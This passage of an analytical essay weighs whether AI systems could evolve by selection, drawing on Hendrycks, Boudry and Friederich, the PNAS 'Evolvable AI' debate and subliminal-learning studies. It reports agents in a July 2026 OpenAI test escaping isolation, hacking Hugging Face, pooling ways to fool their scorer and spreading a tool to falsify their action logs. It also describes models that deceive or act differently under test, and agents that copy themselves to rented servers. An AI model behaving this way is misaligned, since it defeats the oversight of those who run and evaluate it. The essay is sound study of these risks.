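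None of these experiments tested whether evolving programs could spread from one ordinary computer to another. Schmidgall's came closest, because his programs ran as separate processes under a normal operating system, but his supervising program limited their number and he had decided in advance which settings could change. Ray and Lenski's group compared their own programs with computer viruses, which spread but did not evolve unless a person altered them.

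## Selection by people and selection by circumstances

In Tierra nobody chose which programs survived, whereas in Avida the experimenter set the rewards. Darwin drew a similar contrast between nature and breeders. Boudry and Friederich recount in *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025) that he began with breeders who deliberately choose which animals and plants reproduce. He then described people who change a breed unintentionally by keeping the individuals they like best, and finally turned to nature, where nobody chooses.

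The results of selection depend heavily on who or what does the selecting. People have bred many kinds of dog for obedience, often killing dogs that attack people or refusing to breed from them, and have got the docile dogs they wanted. Farmers who spray a field with insecticide also kill some insects and spare others, but they don't decide which. If a few insects carry a gene that helps them survive the poison, those insects produce most of the next generation, and eventually the poison stops working.

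Selection by people and selection by circumstances follow the same arithmetic. Suppose half of a population of programs has a trait that makes deletion harder. If those programs leave 1.2 copies for every 1.0 that the others leave, their share rises from 50% to about 55% in one round and to about 86% in ten. Now suppose developers look for the trait and cull programs that have it, reducing their copies to 0.5 for every 1.0 that the others leave. Their share falls to 33% in one round and to about 0.1% in ten. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so they aren't enough to predict whether the programs will become harder to delete.

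A cull works only if the developers can recognise the trait. Suppose they delete every program their test catches, and the test catches an obvious version of the trait half the time and a subtle version one time in ten. The obvious version now leaves 0.6 copies on average and disappears. The subtle version leaves 1.08, so even if it starts as one program in a thousand, it makes up half the population after about ninety rounds. This result resembles that of the farmers with the insecticide, even though the developers ordered every deletion.

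Blackmore's fourth premise is that replicators evolve for their own spread. If people select which files get copied and can see what they are selecting, then for a file, evolving to spread may mean evolving to please them.

### Hendrycks on competition between firms

Dan Hendrycks (2023) of the Center for AI Safety argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that people will not remain effective breeders of AI. He expects AI systems to meet all of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They will vary because users want different things from them. New systems will resemble old ones because developers reuse code, data and designs. Some will spread further than others because they are cheaper, more accurate or harder to remove.

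Hendrycks adds that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so he expects that it will earn more and that other companies will copy it. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

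Hendrycks deliberately ignores the difference between artificial and natural selection. He thinks people's choices are often "highly constrained", because a company that chooses a safer but less competitive AI loses ground to one that doesn't. He concludes that nearly all commercial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

Hendrycks's historical evidence is the change from programs with explicit rules to deep learning, the method used to train today's AI models. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but developers have discovered some abilities of large language models only after release. Hendrycks says developers gave up this transparency because they were competing to build the most impressive systems. The change is evidence that they accepted opacity in exchange for better performance, but not that AI systems which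 act against their users outsell those that don't.

### The reply in *The Selfish Machine?*

Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI meets Lewontin's minimal conditions, which dog breeding also meets, but then draws a conclusion that follows only from blind selection. People have bred dogs to be unselfish, and a dog that bites may not be bred at all. The objection is sound because, as the worked example shows, a trait can spread or disappear under the same conditions.

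They define domestication as human control of reproduction. By this test, house cats are at best partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates, while AI systems are thoroughly domesticated. People decided to build and release GPT-5; it did not emerge from competition in the wild among slightly different copies that GPT-4 made of itself. If AI systems began copying themselves without supervision, they would be feral, like domestic animals that escape and breed on their own.

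Boudry and Friederich also use Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. AI companies borrow ideas from their rivals and sometimes redesign a system from scratch, so lines of descent become tangled and selection explains less of the result. Boudry and Friederich don't claim that this makes AI safe. Some people breed dogs to attack, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. The dogs and the AI systems would both be domesticated, because people would control which of them reproduced.

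They point out that competition has sometimes made dangerous technology safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and those that neglect safety face regulators, lawsuits and nervous passengers. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

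These examples show that competition does not always make products more dangerous, but the conditions that helped aviation may be missing for AI. A plane crash is easy to notice, and it kills the airline's own customers. An AI system's faults might harm people who never bought it, or appear years after the sale, and in either case customers would have less reason to avoid it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI's opacity and huge range of uses make it harder to regulate than a reactor, but they see no reason why these features should favour selfish systems.

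### Evolvable AI

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They define evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. They think it may emerge soon, according to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library, a governance website.

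Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the standard of success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment, and whatever persists and spreads gets copied. Boudry and Friederich draw nearly the same distinction between domesticated and feral evolution. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the ecosystem scenario is more dangerous, because selfish replication in digital experiments has reliably produced cheating and parasitism.

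Szathmáry helped to develop the theory of major evolutionary transitions, rare events in which life acquires new forms of heredity and new kinds of individual. The paper suggests that evolvable AI could be another. This is close to Blackmore's idea of a third replicator, but the authors are more cautious about how far the transition has progressed. According to *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, they list two thresholds AI has not crossed. People still maintain the systems, and deployment policies still limit open-ended evolution.

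The paper also argues that AI could evolve much faster than living things because it can inherit acquired improvements. Developers, or an AI system itself, could write what the system has learned into the version that later systems inherit. AI systems could also borrow useful code from one another, as bacteria pick up resistance genes. They might even improve by design instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. In a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, Steels calls the potential speed "deeply alarming".

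The speed is a good reason to worry about oversight, but it weakens the comparison with natural selection, because deliberate changes can outweigh the effect of selection, as Gabora argued about culture. Boudry and Friederich make a similar point about self-improving AI systems, which they think would direct their own evolution rather than undergo blind selection. People could lose control of such a process even if it is not Darwinian.

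### Breeding for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that people could lose control even in a breeder scenario. Breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them better at escaping, but AI developers select for intelligence, which is the main advantage people have over the animals they breed. They write that such selection risks "closing the very gap that enables human control" (quoted by Boudry in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*).

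Boudry answers that programmers have selected chess programs for ability for decades, and that these programs now beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control. In his view, intelligence doesn't automatically bring a desire for dominance or self-preservation. Somebody has to program that desire, or it has to evolve over thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess is a poor test, however, because getting better at choosing moves on a board doesn't help a program do anything else. An agent that writes software learns skills that are also useful for getting around restrictions. A reader of Boudry's later essay *What Does AI Want?* raised a case from July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents had no long history of feral evolution, so the incident shows that an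 AI system can break out of a restriction without an evolved survival instinct, but it isn't evidence for Darwinian evolution.

The PNAS paper also warns that an evolving program could manipulate people without being smarter than they are. The rabies virus changes the behaviour of infected mammals in ways that help it spread. Hendrycks cites the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat the ant and become the fluke's next host. People have weaknesses too, such as an appetite for sugar and a desire for affection, and the PNAS paper says current language models can already exploit the desire for affection.

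This is a good argument against waiting for AI to exceed human intelligence before worrying about it. But the virus and the fluke evolved their tricks over a very long period of selection for reaching the next host. A chatbot that flatters lonely people does so because of its training data and a company's decisions about what to reward. The parasites are evidence that blind selection can produce such tricks in something simple, but not that software has undergone that kind of selection.

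### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry set out his objections in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and in a magazine version for Quillette, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). In July, PNAS published a condensed version as a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, with a short answer, *Reply to Boudry*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). Both sides think uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is and whether human selection offers much protection in the meantime.

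The April paper says some AI research is "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario. One of its examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model rewrites a coding agent. The system tests the new version, archives it if it is good enough, and later picks archived agents to modify again. Boudry replies that people chose the tests, which consist of fixing bugs and solving programming problems. An agent has descendants because it does well at tasks people care about, and none reproduces outside the experiment.

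People who choose the tests that decide which software agents a system keeps are breeding those agents. But no person has to look at each agent before the system keeps or discards it, so machines are copying, varying and selecting the agents' code. The code could therefore count as a teme under Blackmore's definitions, as long as choosing the tests in advance doesn't count as human selection. If the code is a teme, then a teme can be thoroughly domesticated, and finding one would not show that anybody had lost control.

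Müller and his co-authors object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. When a developer publishes an AI model's weights, anyone can download and modify the model, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. The April paper says this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that most domestication worked this way. Thousands of farmers and dog owners made their own choices, often without thinking about it, and the results varied. He thinks this variety makes it less likely that all AI systems will converge on selfishness.

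His answer works for traits on which the selectors disagree, but not for traits that help a program spread whoever is choosing. Early farmers may have wanted different things from wheat, but those who harvested it by cutting the stalks all gathered more grain from plants that held on to their seeds. They sowed some of that grain, so such plants became more common without any farmer needing to notice the trait. Similarly, hobbyists with different tastes might all favour models that are easy to install and hard to remove.

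A company may select its model for docility, but after release, a platform that uses the model may select for engagement, and a criminal may select for the ability to attack computers. The April paper says these later stages could bring back selfish traits. Boudry accepts that this could do harm, but he compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive, where the harm comes from people pursuing profit rather than from blind evolution.

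The two sides also disagree about the word "selfish". The paper asks who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicating chemical. Boudry thinks this is like saying that poodles' genes manipulate people by making poodles fluffy. That isn't strictly false, but people's liking for fluffy dogs already explains the breed. In their earlier paper, he and Friederich say that the idea of selfish replicators is useful mainly when no intentional agent is doing the selecting. This limits Blackmore's fourth premise, since the idea that temes evolve for their own benefit adds little to our understanding of software that people knowingly choose.

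The April paper says AI models already show "deceptive competence", and that hidden behaviours can survive safety training until a cue triggers them. Boudry thinks the models mostly continue the kind of story they are given, so a model in a scenario about a rogue AI writes what a rogue AI would write. A Darwinian explanation would require deceptive systems to outcompete honest ones over many generations because of their deception. He believes the opposite is happening, since companies retrain models that deceive people. Müller and colleagues reply that the origin of deception doesn't matter, because it gives an AI system leverage over people whether it comes from evolution or training. They say this leverage could help the system gain the ability to copy itself and so lead to an ecosystem scenario.

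They are right on the question of control, because a lie can do the same damage whatever produced it. Boudry's July essay returns to the evolutionary question. He says that a moth with deceptive markings leaves more offspring because the markings fool predators, but that a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend at all on whether it deceives anyone. This claim is too strong. As Hendrycks points out, developers reward answers that people believe are right, so a false answer that fits people's mistakes can earn a reward. If developers build the next model from the one with the best ratings, deceptive answers may have helped to produce more models that give them.

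Müller and colleagues say that developers will inevitably evaluate complex AI "phenotypically", judging a system by what it does because they can't fully understand how it works. They may then miss rare failures. For example, if a system fails catastrophically once in 10,000 runs, a developer who tests it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If the system then runs a million times a day after release, it would fail about a hundred times a day.

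Boudry replies that breeders always worked like this. They knew nothing about DNA, and sometimes a crop such as the potato unexpectedly turned poisonous. Unlike a potato, though, an AI system might behave differently when it is being tested. Boudry and Friederich had considered a system that hides its selfishness during tests, and objected that this argument is circular, because the system would have to be selfish already. Ofria's Avida programs suggest that it wouldn't, since they had no selfish aims to hide and still evolved to stop copying while his system was measuring them.

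Müller and colleagues argue that regulators should act on the worst outcome that experts consider possible, because waiting for certainty could be disastrous. In his July essay, Boudry objects that this neglects the benefits people give up. He cites countries that suspended a Covid vaccine over a risk of blood clots, although Covid itself caused far more clots. Both arguments concern what to do under uncertainty, and neither helps estimate how likely an ecosystem scenario is.

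The same is largely true of their argument about Covid's origins. In the April paper, they asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry took this as a claim about evolution and replied that the virus came from a lineage with a very long history in wild animals, whereas AI has never been wild. They answered that they were comparing failures of regulation, because experts had known how animal viruses could reach people.

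### If AI went feral

Boudry expects some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them. He also accepts the April paper's warning that incomplete control would make matters worse. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria, and attempts to delete an evolving AI would likewise select for versions better at avoiding deletion, as happened with the subtle version of the trait in the worked example.

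He doesn't think this would lead to catastrophe. Computer viruses have competed with security software for decades, and some even alter their own code, but neither side has won permanently. Parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and people would have well-behaved AI systems to help hunt the feral ones. One of his readers added that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into them, so an escaped AI system would probably start out fairly docile too.

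These are reasonable grounds for doubting that feral AI would kill everyone, but weaker grounds for expecting people to control it. Influenza hasn't wiped people out, but they don't control it. The record of parasites is also somewhat misleading, because any species that a parasite exterminated is no longer here for biologists to study. If docility reduced the number of copies, selection could remove it over enough generations.

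### People who choose under pressure

Many real cases fall between careful breeding and blind selection. Hendrycks imagines two AI agents, one easy to switch off and the other so entangled in a company's daily work that switching it off would be expensive. Suppose a company starts with equal numbers of both. Each year its managers shut down 30% of the easy ones and 10% of the entangled ones, then replace them with copies of the agents that remain. The entangled agents' share rises to 56% after one year and 78% after five. The managers make all these decisions, though none of them wants agents that are hard to switch off.

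This is what Darwin meant by unconscious selection, and it shows that human involvement isn't enough to keep a trait under control. The managers could still notice the trend and start removing entangled agents first. But that would cost money in the short term, and they might decide they couldn't afford it if their competitors didn't do the same.

An automatic ranking can have a similar effect. Suppose a company offers several versions of a companion chatbot, and software directs more users to whichever version keeps people talking longest, then generates new versions from it. A chatbot that makes people feel guilty about leaving might do very well, although nobody at the company intended that when choosing to measure conversation length. Boudry would rightly call this breeding for profit, but the company may not know which traits it is breeding.

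Hendrycks is wrong to treat all such cases as natural selection, because this obscures how they differ in what it would take to change the result. The chatbot company can change its own measure. If competition prevents any one company from acting, a law that applies to all of them may work, as safety rules did for airlines. Feral programs would have no owner to regulate. Boudry's category of domestication is also too broad, because it includes both an attentive breeder and a manager who doesn't notice what his decisions favour.

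### What the evidence favours

The evidence favours Boudry's view of the present situation. Companies decide which models to train, release and withdraw, and the self-improving systems in the April paper mostly run in closed test environments. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, but they say this ability is "not yet a consequence of evolution". Copying is only one of the conditions for evolution, and nobody in this exchange has identified a population of AI systems outside human control in which inherited differences affect which ones spread.

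Müller and colleagues make the stronger argument about whether breeding is safe. Boudry cites the commentator Will Rinehart, who says competition has pushed companies to improve their models' scores on tests of alignment (how well the models behave as people intend). That is encouraging, but higher scores could mean the models behave better or only that they have become better at the tests. The difference matters most for the traits that developers find hardest to detect.

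Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable thresholds to use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems. Anyone trying to settle this dispute needs them too. The strongest evidence against Boudry would be a line of AI copies that lasted for many generations without an owner, in which some inherited trait became more common because it led to more copies. One escaped copy, or even a thousand identical ones, would not be enough. Inside companies, the evidence would be a trait that becomes more common from one release to the next even though developers are trying to remove it. Developers would have to measure the trait with tests that were not used to train the models or choose between them.

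## What is copied between AI systems

Information passes between AI systems when developers copy trained models, agents exchange notes and messages, users paste a chatbot's words into new conversations, or new models are trained on text that older models wrote. Any of these could produce a line of copies that evolves, depending on what gets copied, where the changes come from, who or what chooses between the versions, and how many generations the line lasts.

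### Model weights

Computers copy weights exactly, so weights easily meet the condition of heredity. Variation comes mainly from fine-tuning, further training that adapts a copy of a finished model to a new purpose. Developers often use a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of numbers to add to them. Either way, anyone who copies the altered model also copies the changes and can fine-tune it again, so a line of weights can last for many generations.

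Developers do most of the selecting, but users sometimes influence it. In August 2025 OpenAI retired GPT-4o, a model that some users regarded as a friend or even a lover. They campaigned against the decision, and the model was back online a few days later, as Adele Lopez recounts in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 essay. The behaviour that won users' affection also helped keep the model in use. This is a small example of users selecting on weights, though their campaign only preserved the model and didn't give it any descendants.

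Weights are also hard to move. A model with 500 billion numbers, at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte. Sending it over a slow home connection that uploads ten million bits per second would take more than nine days.

### The files that give an agent its character

Early in 2026 many people began running agents with OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to software tools. The model usually runs on a company's servers, and anyone can download the program. A few text files distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. They hold its instructions, a description of its character and notes on what it has done. The files total about 50 kilobytes, one twenty-millionth of a terabyte, and the same slow connection could send them in a fraction of a second.

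Some AI safety researchers therefore expect these files to spread out of control sooner than weights will. Suppose an owner asks her agent to copy itself to a rented server. The agent rents the server, installs the program, copies its files across and starts a new agent with the same character and instructions. If the owner then loses interest, or if an agent copies itself unasked and finds a way to pay for the server, the copy has no supervisor. An agent that spreads like this is called a personality self-replicator.

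These files also vary easily. Agents add to their notes and can rewrite their own instructions. A language model can usually follow a reworded instruction, whereas changing a word in a program may stop it from running. Parts of one agent's files can also be copied into another's. Versions that lead agents to make more copies, earn more money or attract less attention should become more common. The researchers contrast this with computer viruses, which copy themselves easily but cannot find a way around a new obstacle, and with memes, which need people to spread them.

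The argument is plausible, but it is a forecast, and its proponents have no actual example of a line of escaped files. They expect harm such as scams and spam, on the scale of computer viruses, rather than an AI takeover.

A weakness in the argument is that most of an agent's abilities aren't in the files. The same instructions may produce different behaviour on another model, and a company's update to its model may change every agent that uses it, even though the files stay the same. The files can still be replicators, as Spiegelman's RNA was, but heredity is less reliable than the exact copying of the text suggests, because a feature that helped the parent spread may not help a copy that runs on a different model.

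### Personas that users pass on

Lopez's essay describes a kind of copying in which people do the copying. Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other sites. Many of their owners believed they had "awakened" a conscious being in a chatbot. These personas had similar interests, especially spirals, recursion and their own self-awareness, so Lopez named them Spiral Personas. Lopez found almost no cases from before January 2025, and the number rose sharply at the start of April. Nearly all seemed to begin with GPT-4o.

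Users then posted texts that their personas had written. Some were "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few seeds on a later model, ChatGPT 5, and they worked about half the time. Others were "spores", larger collections of text that preserve a particular persona so it can continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* says personas started projects of this sort in about 30% of cases. It also quotes a Reddit user who joked, "We are being used as copy and paste bots."

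The seeds are memes by Blackmore's definitions. People find them, like them, paste them into chatbots and post them for others, just as they forward jokes. Unusually, a machine writes much of the text, so it supplies variation while people do the copying and most of the selecting. The case closest to an exception is a conversation in which two personas switched to encoded text. Lopez presumes that the users relaying the messages no longer knew what the messages meant. If so, they couldn't choose messages for their content, but they still decided whether to paste them.

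It is less clear that the personas themselves are copies. Lopez thinks the main themes mostly arose independently. One reason is that users were upset to find what they took to be their own insights in other people's posts. GPT-4o apparently also produced such personas without a seed. Two personas may resemble each other because they come from the same weights, and a seed may only trigger what the model was already disposed to do, much as seeing someone yawn can make a person yawn. One could test this by putting an arbitrary detail, such as an invented name, into some seeds. If later personas included the name in seeds they wrote, they would be inheriting something from the text.

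Readers of the essay disagreed about the word "parasitic". One compared it to describing Christianity as a text that infects people, without mentioning what Christians believe. He argued that if users think a persona is a conscious being in distress, posting on its behalf is misguided kindness and needs no further explanation. Another reader replied that the personas' claims, true or not, would help them spread. The first answered that this was why one had to study what people believed, since otherwise nobody could predict which texts would spread. Lopez replied that a host's good intentions don't make something less of a parasite, and gave the example of a fungus that makes an ant happy to spread it.

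The first reader is right that if people are choosing what to pass on, an explanation must include their reasons, because those reasons are the selection pressure. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, examines the related problem of what the comparison with parasites would predict.

All of this evidence is anecdotal. Lopez looked for striking cases and did not compare them with a sample of ordinary users, so the essay can't show how common the personas were or which seeds spread best. The phenomenon also declined noticeably in August 2025, which Lopez attributes to the retirement of GPT-4o. If that is correct, one company's decision to retire a model affected the personas more than any difference between their seeds did.

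### Traits hidden in training data

There is much better evidence that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that appears unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. It can occur during distillation, in which developers train a "student" model to imitate the output of a "teacher" model.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the basic subliminal learning experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answers that weren't properly formatted lists of numbers and fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the rest. The student never saw the instruction about the animal. They then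 asked it for its favourite animal. For comparison, they trained a second student on numbers from a teacher that had received no such instruction.

The students often picked up the teacher's preference. In an extension of the experiment to politicians, a student of the model Qwen answered "Donald Trump" about 78% of the time, compared with about 0.06% for the comparison student. Yet a statistical test was barely better than chance at distinguishing the teacher's number lists from ordinary ones.

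The effect was far from universal. Students trained on numbers from a teacher that favored elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name that animal. Ministral, another model van der Weijden and colleagues tested, showed almost no effect.

Training adjusts the student's weights to make the numbers it generates more like the teacher's. The usual explanation is that, because both models started from the same weights, this adjustment also tends to make the student more like the teacher in other ways. In a model with different starting weights, the same numbers would have no particular connection with owls or elephants.

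Experiments mostly support this, but the limit isn't absolute. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animals with teachers and students from two model families, Qwen and OLMo, and found no transfer in either direction. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran many more trials on smaller models. They counted how often a student named the target animal with a higher probability than any of the comparison students did:

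| Teacher and student | Share of students above every comparison student | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Models of different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The lower figures are still well above chance, so unrelated models can pass on a preference, though usually a weak one.

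Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is between copies of the same model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they adjusted all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. When training and testing used the same system prompt, one student named wolves up to 50.4% of the time, up from 8.9%, but it never exceeded 13.1% when tested without a system prompt. However, Tang and colleagues got transfer when adjusting all the weights of a small model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

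Passing traits from a teacher model to a student through unrelated data is much less accurate than copying a file. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that more complex abilities can also pass this way, but the students always fell short of their teachers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student often acquires a trait related to its teacher's, such as a preference for a similar colour. The process therefore produces variation, but a trait may fade quickly. If each student kept 60% of its teacher's extra preference, only about 8% would remain after five generations. Inheritance would probably also stop whenever a developer switched to a model with different starting weights.

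The larger gap is in selection. These experiments cover one step from teacher to student, and the researchers chose which traits to pass on. A fondness for owls doesn't make anyone more likely to use a model as a teacher, so it is what Dawkins calls a passive replicator. A trait could still spread by accident if many developers used a very capable model with that trait as a teacher. Selection would favour the trait itself only if the trait made developers more likely to choose the model, perhaps by raising its scores on their tests.

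### Messages between agents

Agents can also copy from one another. Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon had more than two million registered agents, according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026). In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) analysed the forum's first three and a half days and found that 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates of a few viral templates. There was little conversation, and 93.5% of comments received no reply.

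That is a lot of copying, but exact duplicates supply no variation. It is also uncertain whether agents did the copying. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) notes that the forum had weak or no checks on whether a person or an agent was running an account. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of the upvotes. This difference in popularity would matter to evolution only if agents made altered copies of the popular posts and those copies kept the posts' appeal.

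The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are a better case, because investigators could read both their messages and their written reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI on the investigation they report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible, and an agent with one of these found that it could leave text in a shared storage system and asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted there. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to fool the software that would score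 them. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Most of the messages were ordinary questions, answers and assignments, which other agents did not copy. Some of the agents' habits did spread, and the investigators traced how one of them began. On 9 July an agent created a mailbox, a separate place on the board where others could leave it messages, but no other agent used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, did the same because the main list had become too crowded. This time others left messages. Later, an agent looked at another agent's mailbox and wrote in its reasoning that it would use the new convention to shorten its own list of messages. It created its own mailbox, which eventually held 124 entries.

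The agents' methods of signing messages have a similar history. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to attach a cryptographic signature, a code that lets others confirm who wrote a message. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures, using slightly different versions of the scheme. Another wave of agents, which weren't part of the original group, later found the board and adopted signing from the messages already there.

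An agent posted a program for falsifying part of the record of its own actions. Other agents reproduced it, at least one extended it, and more capable versions followed over several rounds. The investigators found clear signs of the program's use in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The agents also rejected some methods. After one agent tried a risky procedure and its run ended permanently, others posted warnings not to repeat it.

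Here machines did copy, vary and select the same information. An agent copied a method from another agent's post, changed it and posted the result. Other agents then decided whether to use it. No person chose among the versions, and OpenAI did not want any of them to spread. The methods count as temes under both of Blackmore's definitions, unless people's influence on the agents' training disqualifies them.

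They are a modest example, though. The agents improved the tool mostly by deliberate redesign, so selection explains only part of the result. The methods also spread because agents found them useful, as most useful memes do among people. The closest thing to a selfish meme was the practice of giving up one's own chance of passing the test to run a risky experiment for the group. Agents recruited others for these experiments and pressed reluctant ones to go through with them. But the agents' reasoning often mentioned a wish to help their peers, and an OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught them to collaborate in some cases. That may explain the sacrifices without the idea of a selfish meme.

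Shared weights also make it hard to tell copying from independent invention here, since about 95% of the agents ran on the same model. OpenAI erased an earlier message board on 6 July, but agents had set up a new one by the 8th, and the agent that started the main board didn't know about the earlier one. Because similar agents in the same situation kept inventing similar things, counting the agents that used mailboxes would overstate how many had copied the idea. The best evidence of copying comes from the few cases where an agent refers to another agent's example in its reasoning.

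The investigators used AI agents to search the transcripts and warn that the agents made mistakes, some of which probably remain. The investigators were also trying to explain an attack rather than measure evolution, so they did not work out whether one variant of a method produced more copies than another.

### How the candidates compare

The candidates differ most in who does the selecting and in how much of a line anyone has observed.

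| Candidate | Who or what copies | Who or what varies | Who or what selects | Generations observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | People, using ordinary software | Training that people set up | Developers and users | Several |
| Agents' character files | Agents or their owners | Agents and owners | Unknown outside human control | No documented line of escaped copies |
| Seeds for chatbot personas | People | Chatbots and users | Mostly users | Probably several, but only from anecdotes |
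| Traits hidden in training data | Training on a teacher's output | Imperfect transfer | Researchers, in the experiments | One |
| Methods on the July message board | Agents | Agents | Agents | A few, over several days |

Weights meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, but people choose which models get copied, so their evolution is a form of selective breeding. The seeds probably meet the conditions too, as memes that a machine helps to write. However, nobody has measured whether particular differences between seeds affect how often people pass them on.

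On present evidence, agents' files and hidden traits can both vary and pass on their variations, but nobody has shown that a difference in either makes it spread further without people choosing it. The files seem more likely to meet this third condition, because an instruction that leads an agent to copy its files directly increases the number of copies. A preference hidden in training data spreads only if a developer chooses the teacher model and starts the training.

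Only the methods on the message board seem to have met all three conditions with machines doing the copying, varying and selecting. But just a handful of traced cases support the claim that some variants spread because of their differences. People had trained the model, set the tasks and started every run. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the board shut them down, and activity on the board fell sharply.

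## Whether copies can spread and survive without permission

The agents on the July 2026 message board could copy one another's methods only while OpenAI's test kept running. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network, without a person starting each copy or any one company keeping it running. People have been writing worms since the 1980s, so software has long spread without the permission of the computers' owners.

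That record also shows that survival and evolution don't always occur together. A worm whose copies are all identical can last for years without evolving. Ray's programs in Tierra evolved, but none could survive once somebody closed Tierra.

### Worms that outlasted their makers

Conficker began infecting Windows computers in late 2008. Its makers released several versions over the next few months, while defenders took control of the Internet addresses the makers could use to send it instructions. The makers eventually abandoned it. Six years after the takeover, researchers at Delft University of Technology found that nearly a million computers were still infected. The worm was no longer useful to its makers, and it had stopped changing because nobody was writing new versions.

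Mirai infects routers, cameras and other household devices. Each copy exists only in working memory, so switching the device off erases it. Even so, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, recorded signs of infection from more than 96 million Internet addresses between January 2016 and April 2018. The number of devices was probably much smaller, since one device can have many addresses over time. Mirai's three creators pleaded guilty in an American court in December 2017, but its code was already public and other people were adapting it to new targets. *Can ISPs help mitigate IoT malware?*, which draws on more than four years of data, describes Mirai's variants as still among the dominant families of malicious software for such devices.

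Mirai therefore has longevity in Dawkins's sense, even though a single copy may last less than an hour. It has also improved over the years, but people wrote the improvements, so selection has acted only on designs they supplied.

Many computer viruses scramble their own code whenever they copy themselves, so that security software won't recognise them. This creates variation, but improvements usually don't build up, because each copy gets a new disguise instead of inheriting its parent's, even if the parent's worked unusually well.

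### How quickly each copy must make another

A worm persists if it makes copies faster than people remove them. Let *b* be the number of successful new copies that each copy makes per day, and *r* the share of copies removed per day. If both rates are constant, the number of copies *N* changes at the rate

d*N*/d*t* = (*b* − *r*)*N*

and after *t* days it is *N*₀e^((*b* − *r*)*t*), where *N*₀ is the number at the start. The worm spreads if *b* is greater than *r* and dies out if *b* is smaller. Since a copy lasts 1/*r* days on average, it has to make more than one successful copy in that time. Nothing in this condition requires the copies to vary.

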